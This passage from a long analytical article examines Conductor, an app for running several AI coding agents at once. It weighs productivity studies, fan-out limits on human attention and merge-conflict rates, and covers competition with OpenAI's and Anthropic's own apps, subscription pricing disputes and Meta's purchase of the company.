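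This resolves much of Holtz's complaint about laptops. A developer with a desktop Mac at home can start a long task, go out, and answer the agent's questions from a train, without building a template or putting code on rented machines. The developer may still have to pay the $50, because the price list puts the phone app under Pro and it's unclear whether free users can use remote control.

Remote control adds no memory or processing power, so ten agents still share one Mac and have the same access to the user's files. Colleagues can't join the chat either. These limits matter little to one developer with a few long tasks, and long runs alone are a weak reason to move to the cloud. The case is stronger for teams that want to share sessions, run agents on a schedule, or keep agents away from the files on their own computers.

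## Whether running agents in parallel produces more finished software

People run several coding agents at once mainly to get more done. In Conductor's August 2025 launch thread on Product Hunt, one of the founders wrote that he had merged thousands of lines of code with the app in a month, and a user said it had "5-10x'd my productivity." On Conductor's home page, a product designer at the AI company Thinking Machines says it "feels like going from typing with two fingers to having eight arms."

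The reasoning behind these claims is that a developer can direct other agents while waiting for the first. With five agents, the developer might get five times as much done if there are five independent tasks. A Conductor user writing for madewithlove describes the skill as "knowing what can happen simultaneously."

Some developers' output has become very large. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when a developer contributed, the estimates for that developer's changes added up to more than 24 hours. This doesn't show that the developer ran several agents, because a single agent with a better model could also do a lot in a day, and changes merged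 on one day may have taken several days to make.

Users' testimony is good evidence of what they observe directly. One person in the launch thread recalls that their team used to run Claude in worktrees by hand and had trouble remembering which Claude belonged to which worktree. If they say Conductor fixed that, it probably did. The "5-10x" claim is weaker evidence, because the user would have to know how long the same work would have taken without the app.

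People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The developers thought AI had sped them up, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at estimating their own time. The thread also overrepresents satisfied users, since people who tried the app and gave up rarely post on its launch page. The company's reply to the "5-10x" user suggests that they had known each other since Melty.

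### How many agents one person can keep busy

The main reason to doubt that parallel agents produce more finished software is that the same person has to write each request, answer each agent's questions and judge each result. Running more agents doesn't give that person more time for this work.

Researchers worked out this limit two decades ago for people controlling several robots. They call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. An early version of the formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe fan-out as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the person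 then needs to get it working well again. For coding agents, the formula becomes:

```
agents one person can keep busy = 1 + unattended time / attention time
```

Suppose the online shop has a long list of small bugs. An agent works on each one for 20 minutes, and then the developer spends 5 minutes checking the result and describing the next bug. While one agent works, the developer has time to deal with four others, so they can keep 1 + 20/5 = 5 agents busy. Each bug takes 5 minutes of the developer's time, so they can finish at most 12 an hour. With one agent, each bug would take 25 minutes, so they would finish 2.4 an hour. In theory, then, five agents produce five times as much as one, and a sixth adds nothing because it would have to wait for the developer.

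Suppose instead that the agents build whole features, each of which takes 180 minutes of an agent working alone and 30 minutes of the developer's attention. The developer can keep 1 + 180/30 = 7 agents busy but finishes only 2 features an hour. This is more work than 12 bug fixes only if the average feature is worth more than six of them.

The maximum number of tasks a developer can finish per hour is 60 divided by the minutes of attention each task needs, regardless of how long the agents work unattended. If the agents could work alone for 360 minutes instead of 180, the developer could keep 13 busy but would still finish only 2 features an hour. Longer runs, which Holtz cites as a reason to move to the cloud, therefore raise output only if each task becomes more valuable without needing proportionally more attention.

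In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula in races where eight people searched a maze with simulated robots. Each person had 18 robots available. Simple robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.46 of them moving. With robots that could plan around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.11, and in a maze with fewer obstacles it was 9.09. The attention each robot needed, calculated from the formula's other two numbers, stayed about the same. This fits the formula, since all the robots had the same controls.

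Another of their races supports the case for an app like Conductor. The researchers gave people a lower-resolution display, so they had to scroll to see the whole maze. The number of planning robots in motion fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robots were as capable as before. A better interface should have the opposite effect. If Conductor cut the time a developer spends on each bug from 5 minutes to 4, the developer could keep 6 agents busy and finish 15 bugs an hour.

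How much attention an app can save depends on what the attention is for. Olsen and Wood think attending to a robot has at least four parts: noticing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the command. Conductor's workspace list helps with noticing, and its saved chats help with recalling. Deciding whether the gift-card code is correct probably takes longer than either, and the app can do less to help with that, beyond showing the diff clearly and starting another agent to review it.

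### Switching, dependent tasks and conflicts

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that don't depend on each other. They also point out that a person returning to a robot needs a little time to understand its situation, and the robot's performance may keep falling during that time.

Suppose the shop's developer needs 2 minutes to remember what each agent was doing. Each bug then takes 7 minutes of attention instead of 5, so the developer can keep only 3.9 agents busy and finish at most 8.6 bugs an hour. If one bug in four also needs a second round of attention because the first fix was wrong, the maximum falls to about 7 an hour, compared with 12 without either delay. These delays are invented, but even small ones matter because they recur on every task.

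Each agent may also need more attention as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Goodrich expected this because people have to keep more in memory. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues offer a model that they found more accurate than those based on neglect time, so the simple formula is best kept for rough planning.

A developer can also run out of tasks that are ready to start. An agent can't build gift card refunds until somebody decides how the shop stores the cards. Olsen and Wood call a related problem task saturation. If only one target is left in the maze, a second robot won't reach it any sooner.

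Tasks that look independent may still produce conflicting changes. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked for pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time in the same repository. They took one pair from each of 747 repositories and were able to test merging the two changes for 716 pairs. Merge conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs written by different agents, such as Codex and Cursor's agent.

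A developer with five open branches has ten pairs of branches, and at the 19.8% rate, about two of those pairs would conflict. Some conflicts are harder to fix than the one in `checkout.js`. In about 42% of them, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created the same file with different contents. For example, two of the shop's agents might each write a new `money.js` for rounding prices, and somebody would have to choose one and adapt the code that used the other.

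These rates may not apply to a careful Conductor user. The pairs came from public projects, where nobody necessarily planned the two tasks to be separate, and some may have been rival attempts at the same task. The higher rate for mixed agents comes from only 115 pairs, and projects that use several agents may differ in other ways. However, Xu and colleagues counted only conflicts in the text, so they would have missed problems like the shop's changed tax rate. They also cite *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset in which 27.67% of agents' pull requests conflicted with their target branch.

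### Studies of people and several agents

No study found so far tests Conductor itself. *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that nearly all the productivity studies it cites cover a developer using one assistant, and few cover one person directing a team of agents.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, come closest. They first interviewed 14 developers at their own research organization who regularly ran several agents. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, most commonly three, and their individual maximums ranged from three to eight. One also described handing small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. Their usual numbers are somewhat below the five and seven agents that the formula gives for the shop.

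All 14 said keeping track of the agents took effort. They missed questions from waiting agents and forgot what they had asked for. One said running five or six agents meant "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another found that when tasks overlapped, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a program that plans which tasks can run together, records each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with ParallelPilot and once without it, on two different projects. They completed an average of 5.69 tasks with the program and 4.19 without it. The number of tasks they completed per minute was 63% higher with the program. The most agents they ran at once averaged 3.25 with it and 2.31 without it.

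The ParallelPilot study is fairly good evidence that supervision software can help people who have already decided to use several agents, but it doesn't show that several agents are better than one, because participants could run several in both halves of the study. The researchers were testing their own program, and only the half with ParallelPilot began with a video on how to supervise agents. Participants didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything, which probably take the most attention in real work. They also didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent with ParallelPilot, and one described relying on its overview as "giving up my internal representation."

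METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff in January 2026, comparing each person's time savings to the number of agents they ran. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time the staff member spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.32 main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

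The pattern supports the claim for parallel agents, but it depends heavily on one person, who may be unusually good at this or have suitable tasks. METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on real productivity, partly because people use agents for things they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member went through eight pull requests and found that about half of the estimated work was in changes they wouldn't have made without AI. The shop's developer might likewise ask an idle agent to redesign the settings page that only they see. The redesign would count as hours saved but wouldn't benefit customers.

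Other experiments have no human supervisor. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) compares a single agent with a main agent that can start helpers. In one set of tests using Claude Code, the agent that could start helpers averaged 95.5 points, compared with 90.7 for the single agent, but cost 3.1 times as much. The gain came from the hard tasks. More agents can therefore improve the result even without a person managing them, but the extra cost would mostly be wasted on an easy bug. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little.

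Some evidence also supports Conductor's practice of giving each task its own chat. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents on switching between unfinished tasks in a single conversation. Their success rate on the main task was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than in uninterrupted sessions, and costs were higher. Agents in separate workspaces don't have to switch between tasks, but the developer still does.

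*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) reports a company survey in which 31% of technical staff who used agents said the agents had increased their mental load, while 51% said they had reduced it. The survey doesn't separate people who ran one agent from people who ran several. Some respondents did reach the limit the formula describes, and one wrote that at some point "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings".

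### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Two large studies measure what happened when developers adopted coding agents, but neither isolates the effect of running several at once. The more favourable one, by He and colleagues, covers a company that told its engineers to double their output. Active developers there opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. The share of pull requests that were later reversed did not rise.

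Other changes at the company accounted for some of that increase. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

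The company's developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features per developer rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those with a lot to build may have used it more. Two stricter statistical methods estimated the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Adoption raised output by an estimated 12% in repositories created before 2022, which could also be chance, compared with 44% in newer ones, so a developer with an old, tangled codebase would probably gain less.

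Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The usage logs record each developer's AI-written code and spending but not how many agents ran at once, so the study can't show how much of the extra output came from parallel work.

Other companies may have had more trouble with quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, reports data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

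### Fewer gains by the time of release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work further, up to the published release. They used GitHub records and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were secretly using AI. Their combined estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone are:

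| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times (an increase of 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (an increase of 30%) |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a weak-link model. At each stage, software needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two can't replace each other at all. The paper's estimate is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the usual formula for one stage is:

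```
output = (0.5 × code^-3 + 0.5 × human effort^-3)^(-1/3)
```

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. This is similar to the fan-out argument, since extra agents can't help much once the work is waiting for a person. It also suggests that it would help to reduce the human effort each change needs or let agents take over more of the later stages.

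The developers in this study weren't assigned tools at random either, so some may have adopted an agent just as they began a busy project. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. Most of the data comes from public projects, so the study provides little evidence about the private software that most companies write.

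The results of the two studies are compatible. Both found a large increase in pull requests. He and colleagues did not measure releases, while Demirer and colleagues did and found a much smaller increase. A company can merge twice as many changes but publish barely more versions.

This could mean that work is piling up before release. The shop's agents may finish gift cards in March, but the launch waits until May because the accountant has to approve the refund rules. It could also mean that each release contains more. If the shop publishes a new version every month, and the May version has twenty improvements instead of ten, customers get more even though the number of releases hasn't changed. So the amount of finished software may have grown by more than 30%, but probably by less than the number of pull requests, which doubled.

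Data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, makes the lower figure a little more convincing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Perhaps many of the new apps are poor, or people need longer to discover them. The figure also leaves out improvements to existing apps, which the shop's developer spends most of the day making.

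### A trial of one agent against several

A randomized trial could settle whether parallel agents help, but measuring time per task no longer works well. METR (2026) found this when it repeated an earlier trial, this time with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but a slowdown remained possible for both groups. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger.

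A better trial would compare one agent with several, so that nobody had to give up AI. Each developer would start with a list of planned features and a written description of what counts as finished. The researchers would divide the list into batches of similar size and value, then randomly choose for each batch whether the developer could run only one agent at a time or as many as they liked. Each developer would work both ways, so the most skilled people couldn't all end up in one group.

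Assigning batches instead of single tasks avoids having to divide overlapping hours between tasks. If the shop's developer checks the tax fix while another agent builds gift cards, the researchers don't have to decide which task those minutes belong to. They only need the total hours for the batch, including colleagues' review time. They would also record model costs, since seven agents can use the models much more than one agent does.

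A study should count features that customers can use and that still work, say, 60 days after release. Someone who doesn't know how many agents built a feature should check it against its original description. This would exclude abandoned branches, changes that another developer had to rewrite, and unplanned work, such as an otherwise idle agent's redesign of the settings page.

Both halves could use Conductor with the same models, so that only the number of agents differed. To learn whether the app itself helps, the researchers would need a third set of batches in which people ran several agents with plain terminals and worktrees. Conductor might be useful even if the best number of agents was only two or three.

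The trial would have to be large. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received an older autocomplete tool. Those with the tool completed an estimated 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Testing the same developers under both conditions would reduce the uncertainty, but released features are rarer than completed tasks, so the trial would still need to run for months. By then, a new model might need less attention per task, which could change the best number of agents.

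## Whether an independent app can last beside the AI companies' own tools

Developers don't need Conductor to run several agents at once, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the agents it was built around, now have their own apps for doing so. The two companies also set the price of using those agents. Meta bought Conductor in November 2026, ending its independence, but the app still relies on agents from Meta's competitors. Other small tools are in the position Conductor was in before the sale.

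### The founders' forecast

Conductor predicts on its careers page that coding agents, which already do the work of junior engineers, will soon do the work of senior ones, and that people will become full-time "AI-managers". Such a manager might now plan work in Linear, talk to colleagues in Slack, start agents in Conductor, correct a file in Cursor and merge on GitHub. The founders think an orchestrator like Conductor has the best chance of becoming the main program because, they say, it is the only one designed for AI from the ground up. If Conductor becomes the leading orchestrator, they expect it to become "a massive company".

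The first part of the forecast has held up fairly well. AI now writes most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, and developers who delegate that much need somewhere to keep track of the work.

It's less clear that this place will be an orchestrator. People who manage other people mostly use email, chat and a list of tasks. An agent could take a bug report from Linear, fix the bug on a rented machine and post the result in Slack, so the developer might rarely open a separate app. Holtz can imagine agents becoming Conductor's main users. If agents create the workspaces and decide when to merge, Conductor's API and rented machines may matter more than its window.

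The founders could also be right about orchestrators and still lose to another company's orchestrator. OpenAI gives much the same reasons for its own app. *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) argues that the hard part is now directing and supervising agents, and that code editors and terminals weren't built for it. So Conductor's claim to have the only tool designed for AI from the start was already doubtful by early 2026.

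### The case for a neutral app

Conductor's main advantage over the AI companies' own apps is that it runs agents from competing companies. A developer can use Claude Code to work on the code for gift cards and Codex to work on the code for sales tax, with the same setup scripts, shortcuts and review screen for both.

This is useful partly because the best choice of model keeps changing. On 29 September 2026 Conductor added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as nearly as good at coding as GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price. Six weeks later it added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A developer trying each new model in its maker's own app would have to learn both apps and set up the shop's repository in each.

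Developers who pay for both Claude and Codex can also switch to Codex when they use up their Claude allowance. And they can ask one company's model to review code written by another's. This might catch more mistakes than a second chat with the same model, since models with different training may miss different mistakes, though Conductor offers no measurements of this.

There's a commercial argument too. OpenAI has little reason to tell a customer that Claude would do a particular job better. Until the sale, Conductor had no agent of its own to favour. (Meta makes one, called Muse Code.)

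Staying neutral takes a lot of work, however, because every agent keeps changing. Between 2 October and 9 November 2026, the copy of Claude Code inside Conductor went from version 2.1.286 to 2.1.321. Codex, Cursor's agent and OpenCode were changing at the same time. The 2 October release notes include two fixes specific to Claude, two to Codex and two to Cursor.

New models can also have faults in Conductor that may not occur in their makers' own apps. GPT-6.1 Sol at first failed for some Conductor users signed in to Codex with ChatGPT, who got an error message that their type of account didn't support it. Some features also come late. Users couldn't redirect Cursor's agent mid-task until 29 September, nearly four months after Conductor added that agent.

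### What OpenAI and Anthropic now offer

According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Codex app for Mac to manage coding agents* (2026), OpenAI released the Codex app for the Mac on 2 February 2026. Conductor had launched about six and a half months earlier. At release, the Codex app could run several agents in separate worktrees and let the user comment on their diffs. A Windows version followed on 4 March.

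According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, an agent can work in the developer's ordinary project folder, in a separate worktree, or on a cloud machine. The app also has a terminal, buttons for a project's common commands, scheduled tasks, and a way to create pull requests. These features cover most of the steps in Conductor's workflow.

OpenAI's app has some advantages because one company makes both the app and the agent. It picks up the history and settings of Codex sessions from the terminal and code editors, so a developer can start the tax fix in a terminal and continue it in the app. The app also runs Codex in a sandbox. By default, the agent can edit files only in the folder or branch it is working in, and has to ask before running a command that needs wider access, such as to the network. Conductor's local agents run without a sandbox, according to its FAQ.

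Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Claude Code already had a tool for entering worktrees, and according to Anthropic's release notes for 13 April 2026, an update let it enter existing ones and improved the cleanup of old worktrees after a merge. That month's notes also mention controlling Claude Code from a phone or web browser. Conductor users got remote control of local workspaces in October 2026.

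Anthropic also redesigned its desktop app for parallel work. Its *Riprogettare Claude Code su desktop per gli agenti paralleli* describes the app as putting "you in the orchestrator seat", and Conductor uses "orchestrator" for its own category. A sidebar lists sessions from several repositories, and the app archives a session once its pull request merges or closes. The app has a terminal, file editor, diff viewer and preview, and sessions can run on the user's computer or in the cloud. Users can also start work from a phone, according to *Desktop application*.

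According to Anthropic's quickstart guide, its app watches the automatic checks after someone opens a pull request and can fix failures without a new request. In Conductor, the developer typically sends the failed check's log to the agent. Anthropic also says that Claude sessions in separate worktrees can pass findings to each other. In the shop example, the tax agent could warn the search agent that it had changed how `settings.js` stores the tax rate, which might prevent the wrong prices in the search results.

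Cursor also had cloud agents by May 2026, so all three companies offered them before Conductor Cloud went on sale in July. OpenAI mentioned Codex in the cloud in its February announcement.

The AI companies' size isn't always an advantage for their apps. In July 2026 OpenAI released a new ChatGPT desktop app that combined Codex with ordinary chat, an assistant for office work and a web browser. Chris (2026), in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App*, found the app sluggish and had mixed first impressions. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, a review of OpenAI's September conference, worried that adding so much at once could spoil the simplicity that had made Codex excellent. A company that makes only an orchestrator doesn't have to add tools for spreadsheets and slides.

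But OpenAI has also kept improving its programming tools. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), it used the same conference to announce Codex for Linux, projects that span several folders, and cloud tasks that keep running after the user closes the laptop and can move between phone, browser and desktop. Conductor released its iPhone app three days later.

Competition from OpenAI hasn't obviously stopped Conductor's growth so far. OpenAI released the Codex app during the months when Conductor claims to have grown tenfold. But many of the new users may have preferred Claude, and an app that runs only Codex would not have replaced Conductor for them.

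OpenAI also reaches far more people. It said in February that over a million developers had used Codex in the past month. By June, Codex had more than five million weekly users, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which draws on interviews by the publication Every. Conductor claimed 100,000 "builders" in August. Someone who runs Codex inside Conductor may count in both groups, and every new Codex user is a possible Conductor user. But OpenAI can show a new feature to millions of programmers the next time they open an app they already have.

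### Conductor beside three alternatives

Companies' comparisons with their rivals are unreliable. Paseo's page, for example, leaves Conductor's box for diff review blank, although Conductor has had a diff view since August 2025. The table therefore uses what each company says about its own product.

| | Agents | Isolation | Operating systems | Licence | Price, besides any AI plan or key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
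| Conductor | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent, OpenCode, Muse Code, Antigravity | Worktrees on the Mac, virtual machines in the cloud | macOS, with an iPhone app | Closed source | Free locally, $50 a month for Pro |
| Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app | Codex | Worktrees with a sandbox, or cloud machines | macOS, Windows, Linux | Closed app, open-source harness | None |
| Claude Code's desktop app | Claude Code | Optional worktrees, or cloud sessions | Includes macOS and Windows | Closed source | None |
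| Paseo | Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and more than 30 others | Worktrees, on any machine the user connects | macOS, Windows, Linux, iOS, Android | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Free |

Conductor has cheaper competitors in Anthropic's own app and Paseo. A developer with Anthropic's $20 plan can use cloud sessions in Anthropic's app without paying for another product, while adding Conductor Pro brings the bill to $70. Someone who mainly wants a choice of agents can use Paseo, which supports more of them than Conductor and is free to use and modify, though its users have to supply their own machines.

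Paseo also gives each worktree a readable web address for its test server, so two copies of the shop can run without a port conflict. It handles pull requests on GitHub, GitLab and several other sites. Paseo starts whichever version of an agent the user has installed, so the user can update Claude Code without waiting for a new release of the app. Conductor supplies its own tested copies of Claude Code and Codex, which should mean fewer surprises for users but makes more work for the company.

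Holtz seems to be responding to this competition by focusing on teamwork. In the interview with Mastra, he compares Conductor with Figma, a design program in which colleagues can watch and edit the same drawing. A team is probably less likely than a single user to switch to another tool, because everyone has to switch at once. This advantage may not last, because 赛博禅心's list of OpenAI's September announcements includes shared tasks for teams.

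### Anthropic's rules for Claude subscriptions

The AI companies could also weaken Conductor without improving their own apps, by making their models more expensive or difficult to use in other apps. Anthropic nearly did this in 2026.

Claude users can buy a subscription, which has a fixed monthly price and a usage limit, or use an API key and pay for all the text the model reads and writes. Subscriptions can be much cheaper for heavy users. In early 2026, a $20 subscription could cover hundreds of dollars' worth of API use by agents running through OpenClaw, another company's app, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*.

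On 13 May Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for use in other companies' apps, charged at the full API rates (The Decoder, *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*). The credit would be a hard cap, and any unused part would expire at the end of the month. Chat and Claude Code in the terminal would stay on the ordinary subscription limits, according to Zed (2026), whose code editor the change also affected.

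The rule also covered Conductor because the credit applied to everything built with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software kit for using Claude Code inside other programs. Conductor runs the ordinary Claude Code but starts it through that kit. If the shop's developer typed "round the sales tax" in Conductor, the work would draw on the credit, while the same request in a terminal would count towards the subscription.

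The difference could be large. Suppose the credit was worth $20, and the shop's three agents each used $4 of Claude a day at API rates. At $12 a day in total, the credit would run out on the second day. The developer could then pay for an API key or move to Anthropic's own app. Conductor's users would probably have reached the cap sooner than most people, since the app is meant to help them run more agents.

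Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the plan. A flat price works only if most customers use much less than the maximum, and The Decoder reports that heavy use through apps like Conductor and OpenClaw was upsetting this balance. VentureBeat notes that the plan explicitly allowed these apps to use subscriptions, which Anthropic had earlier tried to block. So the plan may not have been meant to hurt competitors, though it would still have given subscribers a strong reason to prefer Anthropic's tools.

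Anthropic postponed the change indefinitely on 15 June, the day it was due to start, and Conductor (2026) told users they could keep using their Claude plans as before. But Anthropic could still introduce the change later, and it gave only about a month's notice the first time. It would be hard to build a business on Claude subscriptions when Anthropic can change what they are worth in Conductor at such short notice.

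### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor. Cursor offered them alongside others in its code editor, much as Conductor offers a choice of agents. Then SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for roughly $60 billion.

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It won't supply any future models in the meantime, according to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Competition may also have played a part, since xAI is a direct rival, though OpenAI's statement doesn't mention it.

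OpenAI could do this because its agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. The two companies had worked together for nearly four years before the break. An independent app can therefore lose a supplier because of its new owner, even if the app hasn't changed.

Cursor users might still be able to use OpenAI's models after the cutoff. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they could connect their own API keys, but that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access through Cursor itself. Users with their own keys might therefore lose some of their reasons for using the models in Cursor.

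OpenAI's decision applied to Cursor, not Conductor. It could affect Conductor users who chose an OpenAI model inside Cursor's agent, but they could open a Codex chat in the same workspace and probably continue with little trouble. A neutral app lets developers keep the same workspaces and review tools during a dispute between two suppliers, but it can't protect them from a dispute between a supplier and the company that makes the app.

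### Sign in with ChatGPT

On 29 September, a month after giving notice to Cursor, OpenAI made access easier for other companies' apps. It announced a way for subscribers to use their ChatGPT allowance in those apps, starting with about 15 partners, as Shipper reported. Conductor announced its partnership the same day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents the day's announcements as part of the company's commitment to an open ecosystem.

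"Sign in with ChatGPT" covers two separate permissions. The first gives the app the user's name, email address and profile picture, much like signing in with a Google account. The second lets the app use some of the user's ChatGPT allowance. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* says that users can limit how much the app uses and that sharing the allowance doesn't reveal their ChatGPT conversations. The shop's developer could let Conductor use part of the allowance and keep the rest for other work.

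Conductor's users could already bring their own Codex login, so the partnership made an existing arrangement easier and more official. In the next release, Conductor fixed the new button, which could switch people away from a login they were already using. But an open partnership is worth more to Conductor than being tolerated, especially after the uncertainty over Claude plans.

OpenAI also has something to gain, because a Conductor user who pays for ChatGPT is still its customer but can try Claude with one click. If the ChatGPT plan is simple to connect, that person is more likely to give work to Codex. OpenAI had used this approach before, in May, when Zed (2026) let people use their ChatGPT plans in its editor. This came two days after Anthropic announced its separate credit, and Zed contrasted it with Anthropic's change. Competition between suppliers can therefore help independent apps,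 because a supplier that restricts access may lose customers to a rival inside the same app.

But OpenAI chooses which companies to admit, describing the partners as a limited group and asking other developers to fill in a form. Kilo, which makes an open-source coding tool, tells its users that plan sharing works in launch partners' commercial apps and in open-source apps. If that is the whole rule, Paseo could qualify without a special agreement because its code is open, while Conductor, a closed commercial app, would have to remain a partner. OpenAI could also lose interest in reaching Conductor's users if Codex became so popular that OpenAI no longer needed other apps' help.

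Five weeks after the partnership began, Conductor announced its own change of owner. Its announcement of the partnership doesn't include the terms, so it's unclear whether OpenAI can cancel as it did with Cursor. Access continued at least at first. Conductor's 9 November release, after the Meta announcement, included newer versions of Codex and Claude Code.

### Whether developers want a choice of agents

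An independent app has a better chance of lasting if developers value a choice of agents more than close integration with one. Conductor's early history doesn't show whether they do, because its first users had little besides Claude Code to choose from. They must have come for something else, such as easier worktrees or a better interface, and the AI companies have since built those features too.

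Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, as Hart (2026) reported in *Cursor OpenAI termination ends IDE support November 12*. This seems to suggest that a choice of models matters little, at least where OpenAI is concerned, but Truell had good reason to make the loss sound small, and the figure doesn't show how many developers used OpenAI's models. Suppose 100 developers each do 100 tasks. OpenAI would get 5% of the tasks if five developers used its models for everything and the rest never did, or if all 100 used them for five difficult tasks each. Removing OpenAI would affect five people in the first case, who might leave, and everybody in the second, though perhaps not enough to make them leave.

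Conductor could learn more from its own usage records, without reading anybody's chats. It could measure the share of active users who give at least, say, a fifth of their tasks in a month to a second company's agent. The threshold would leave out people who tried Codex once out of curiosity.

That number could still miss people who use one agent at a time but switch agents over time. If 8,000 of 10,000 users rely on Claude Code alone in March, and 3,000 of them have moved to Codex by September, those 3,000 would look in either month like people who don't care about choice. Yet they may have stayed with Conductor because it let them switch. To detect this, the company would have to follow the same users for several months, particularly around the release of important models.

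Conductor could also use the launch of the Codex app as a test, by comparing departures among people who had used only Codex with departures among people who had used both Codex and Claude Code. People who use two agents are probably heavier users and less likely to leave anyway, so the comparison should use the change in each group's departure rate. If monthly departures rose from 5% to 15% among the Codex-only users but only from 3% to 4% among the others, this would suggest that people are drawn to an app integrated with their agent, and that offering a choice of agents helps Conductor keep users. If neither rate changed, people were probably staying for Conductor's app itself. The same comparison would work for Claude users after Anthropic's redesign.

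Conductor's public figures don't break down its users in any of these ways or include the number who pay, which matters most for a company that has to support itself. A developer who wants a choice of agents mainly as insurance against price rises or a bad new model may be glad to have it in a free app but unwilling to pay $50 a month for it. Conductor would need to know whether people who use several companies' agents buy Pro more often than people who use one. Even if they do, it would have to persuade them to keep paying when Paseo offers a wider choice for free.

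## Meta's purchase and the cancelled shutdown

Conductor no longer needs revenue from its users to keep running. On 4 November 2026 Holtz announced that Meta had bought the company and that the app would close. Eight days later he said the app would continue.

### The sale

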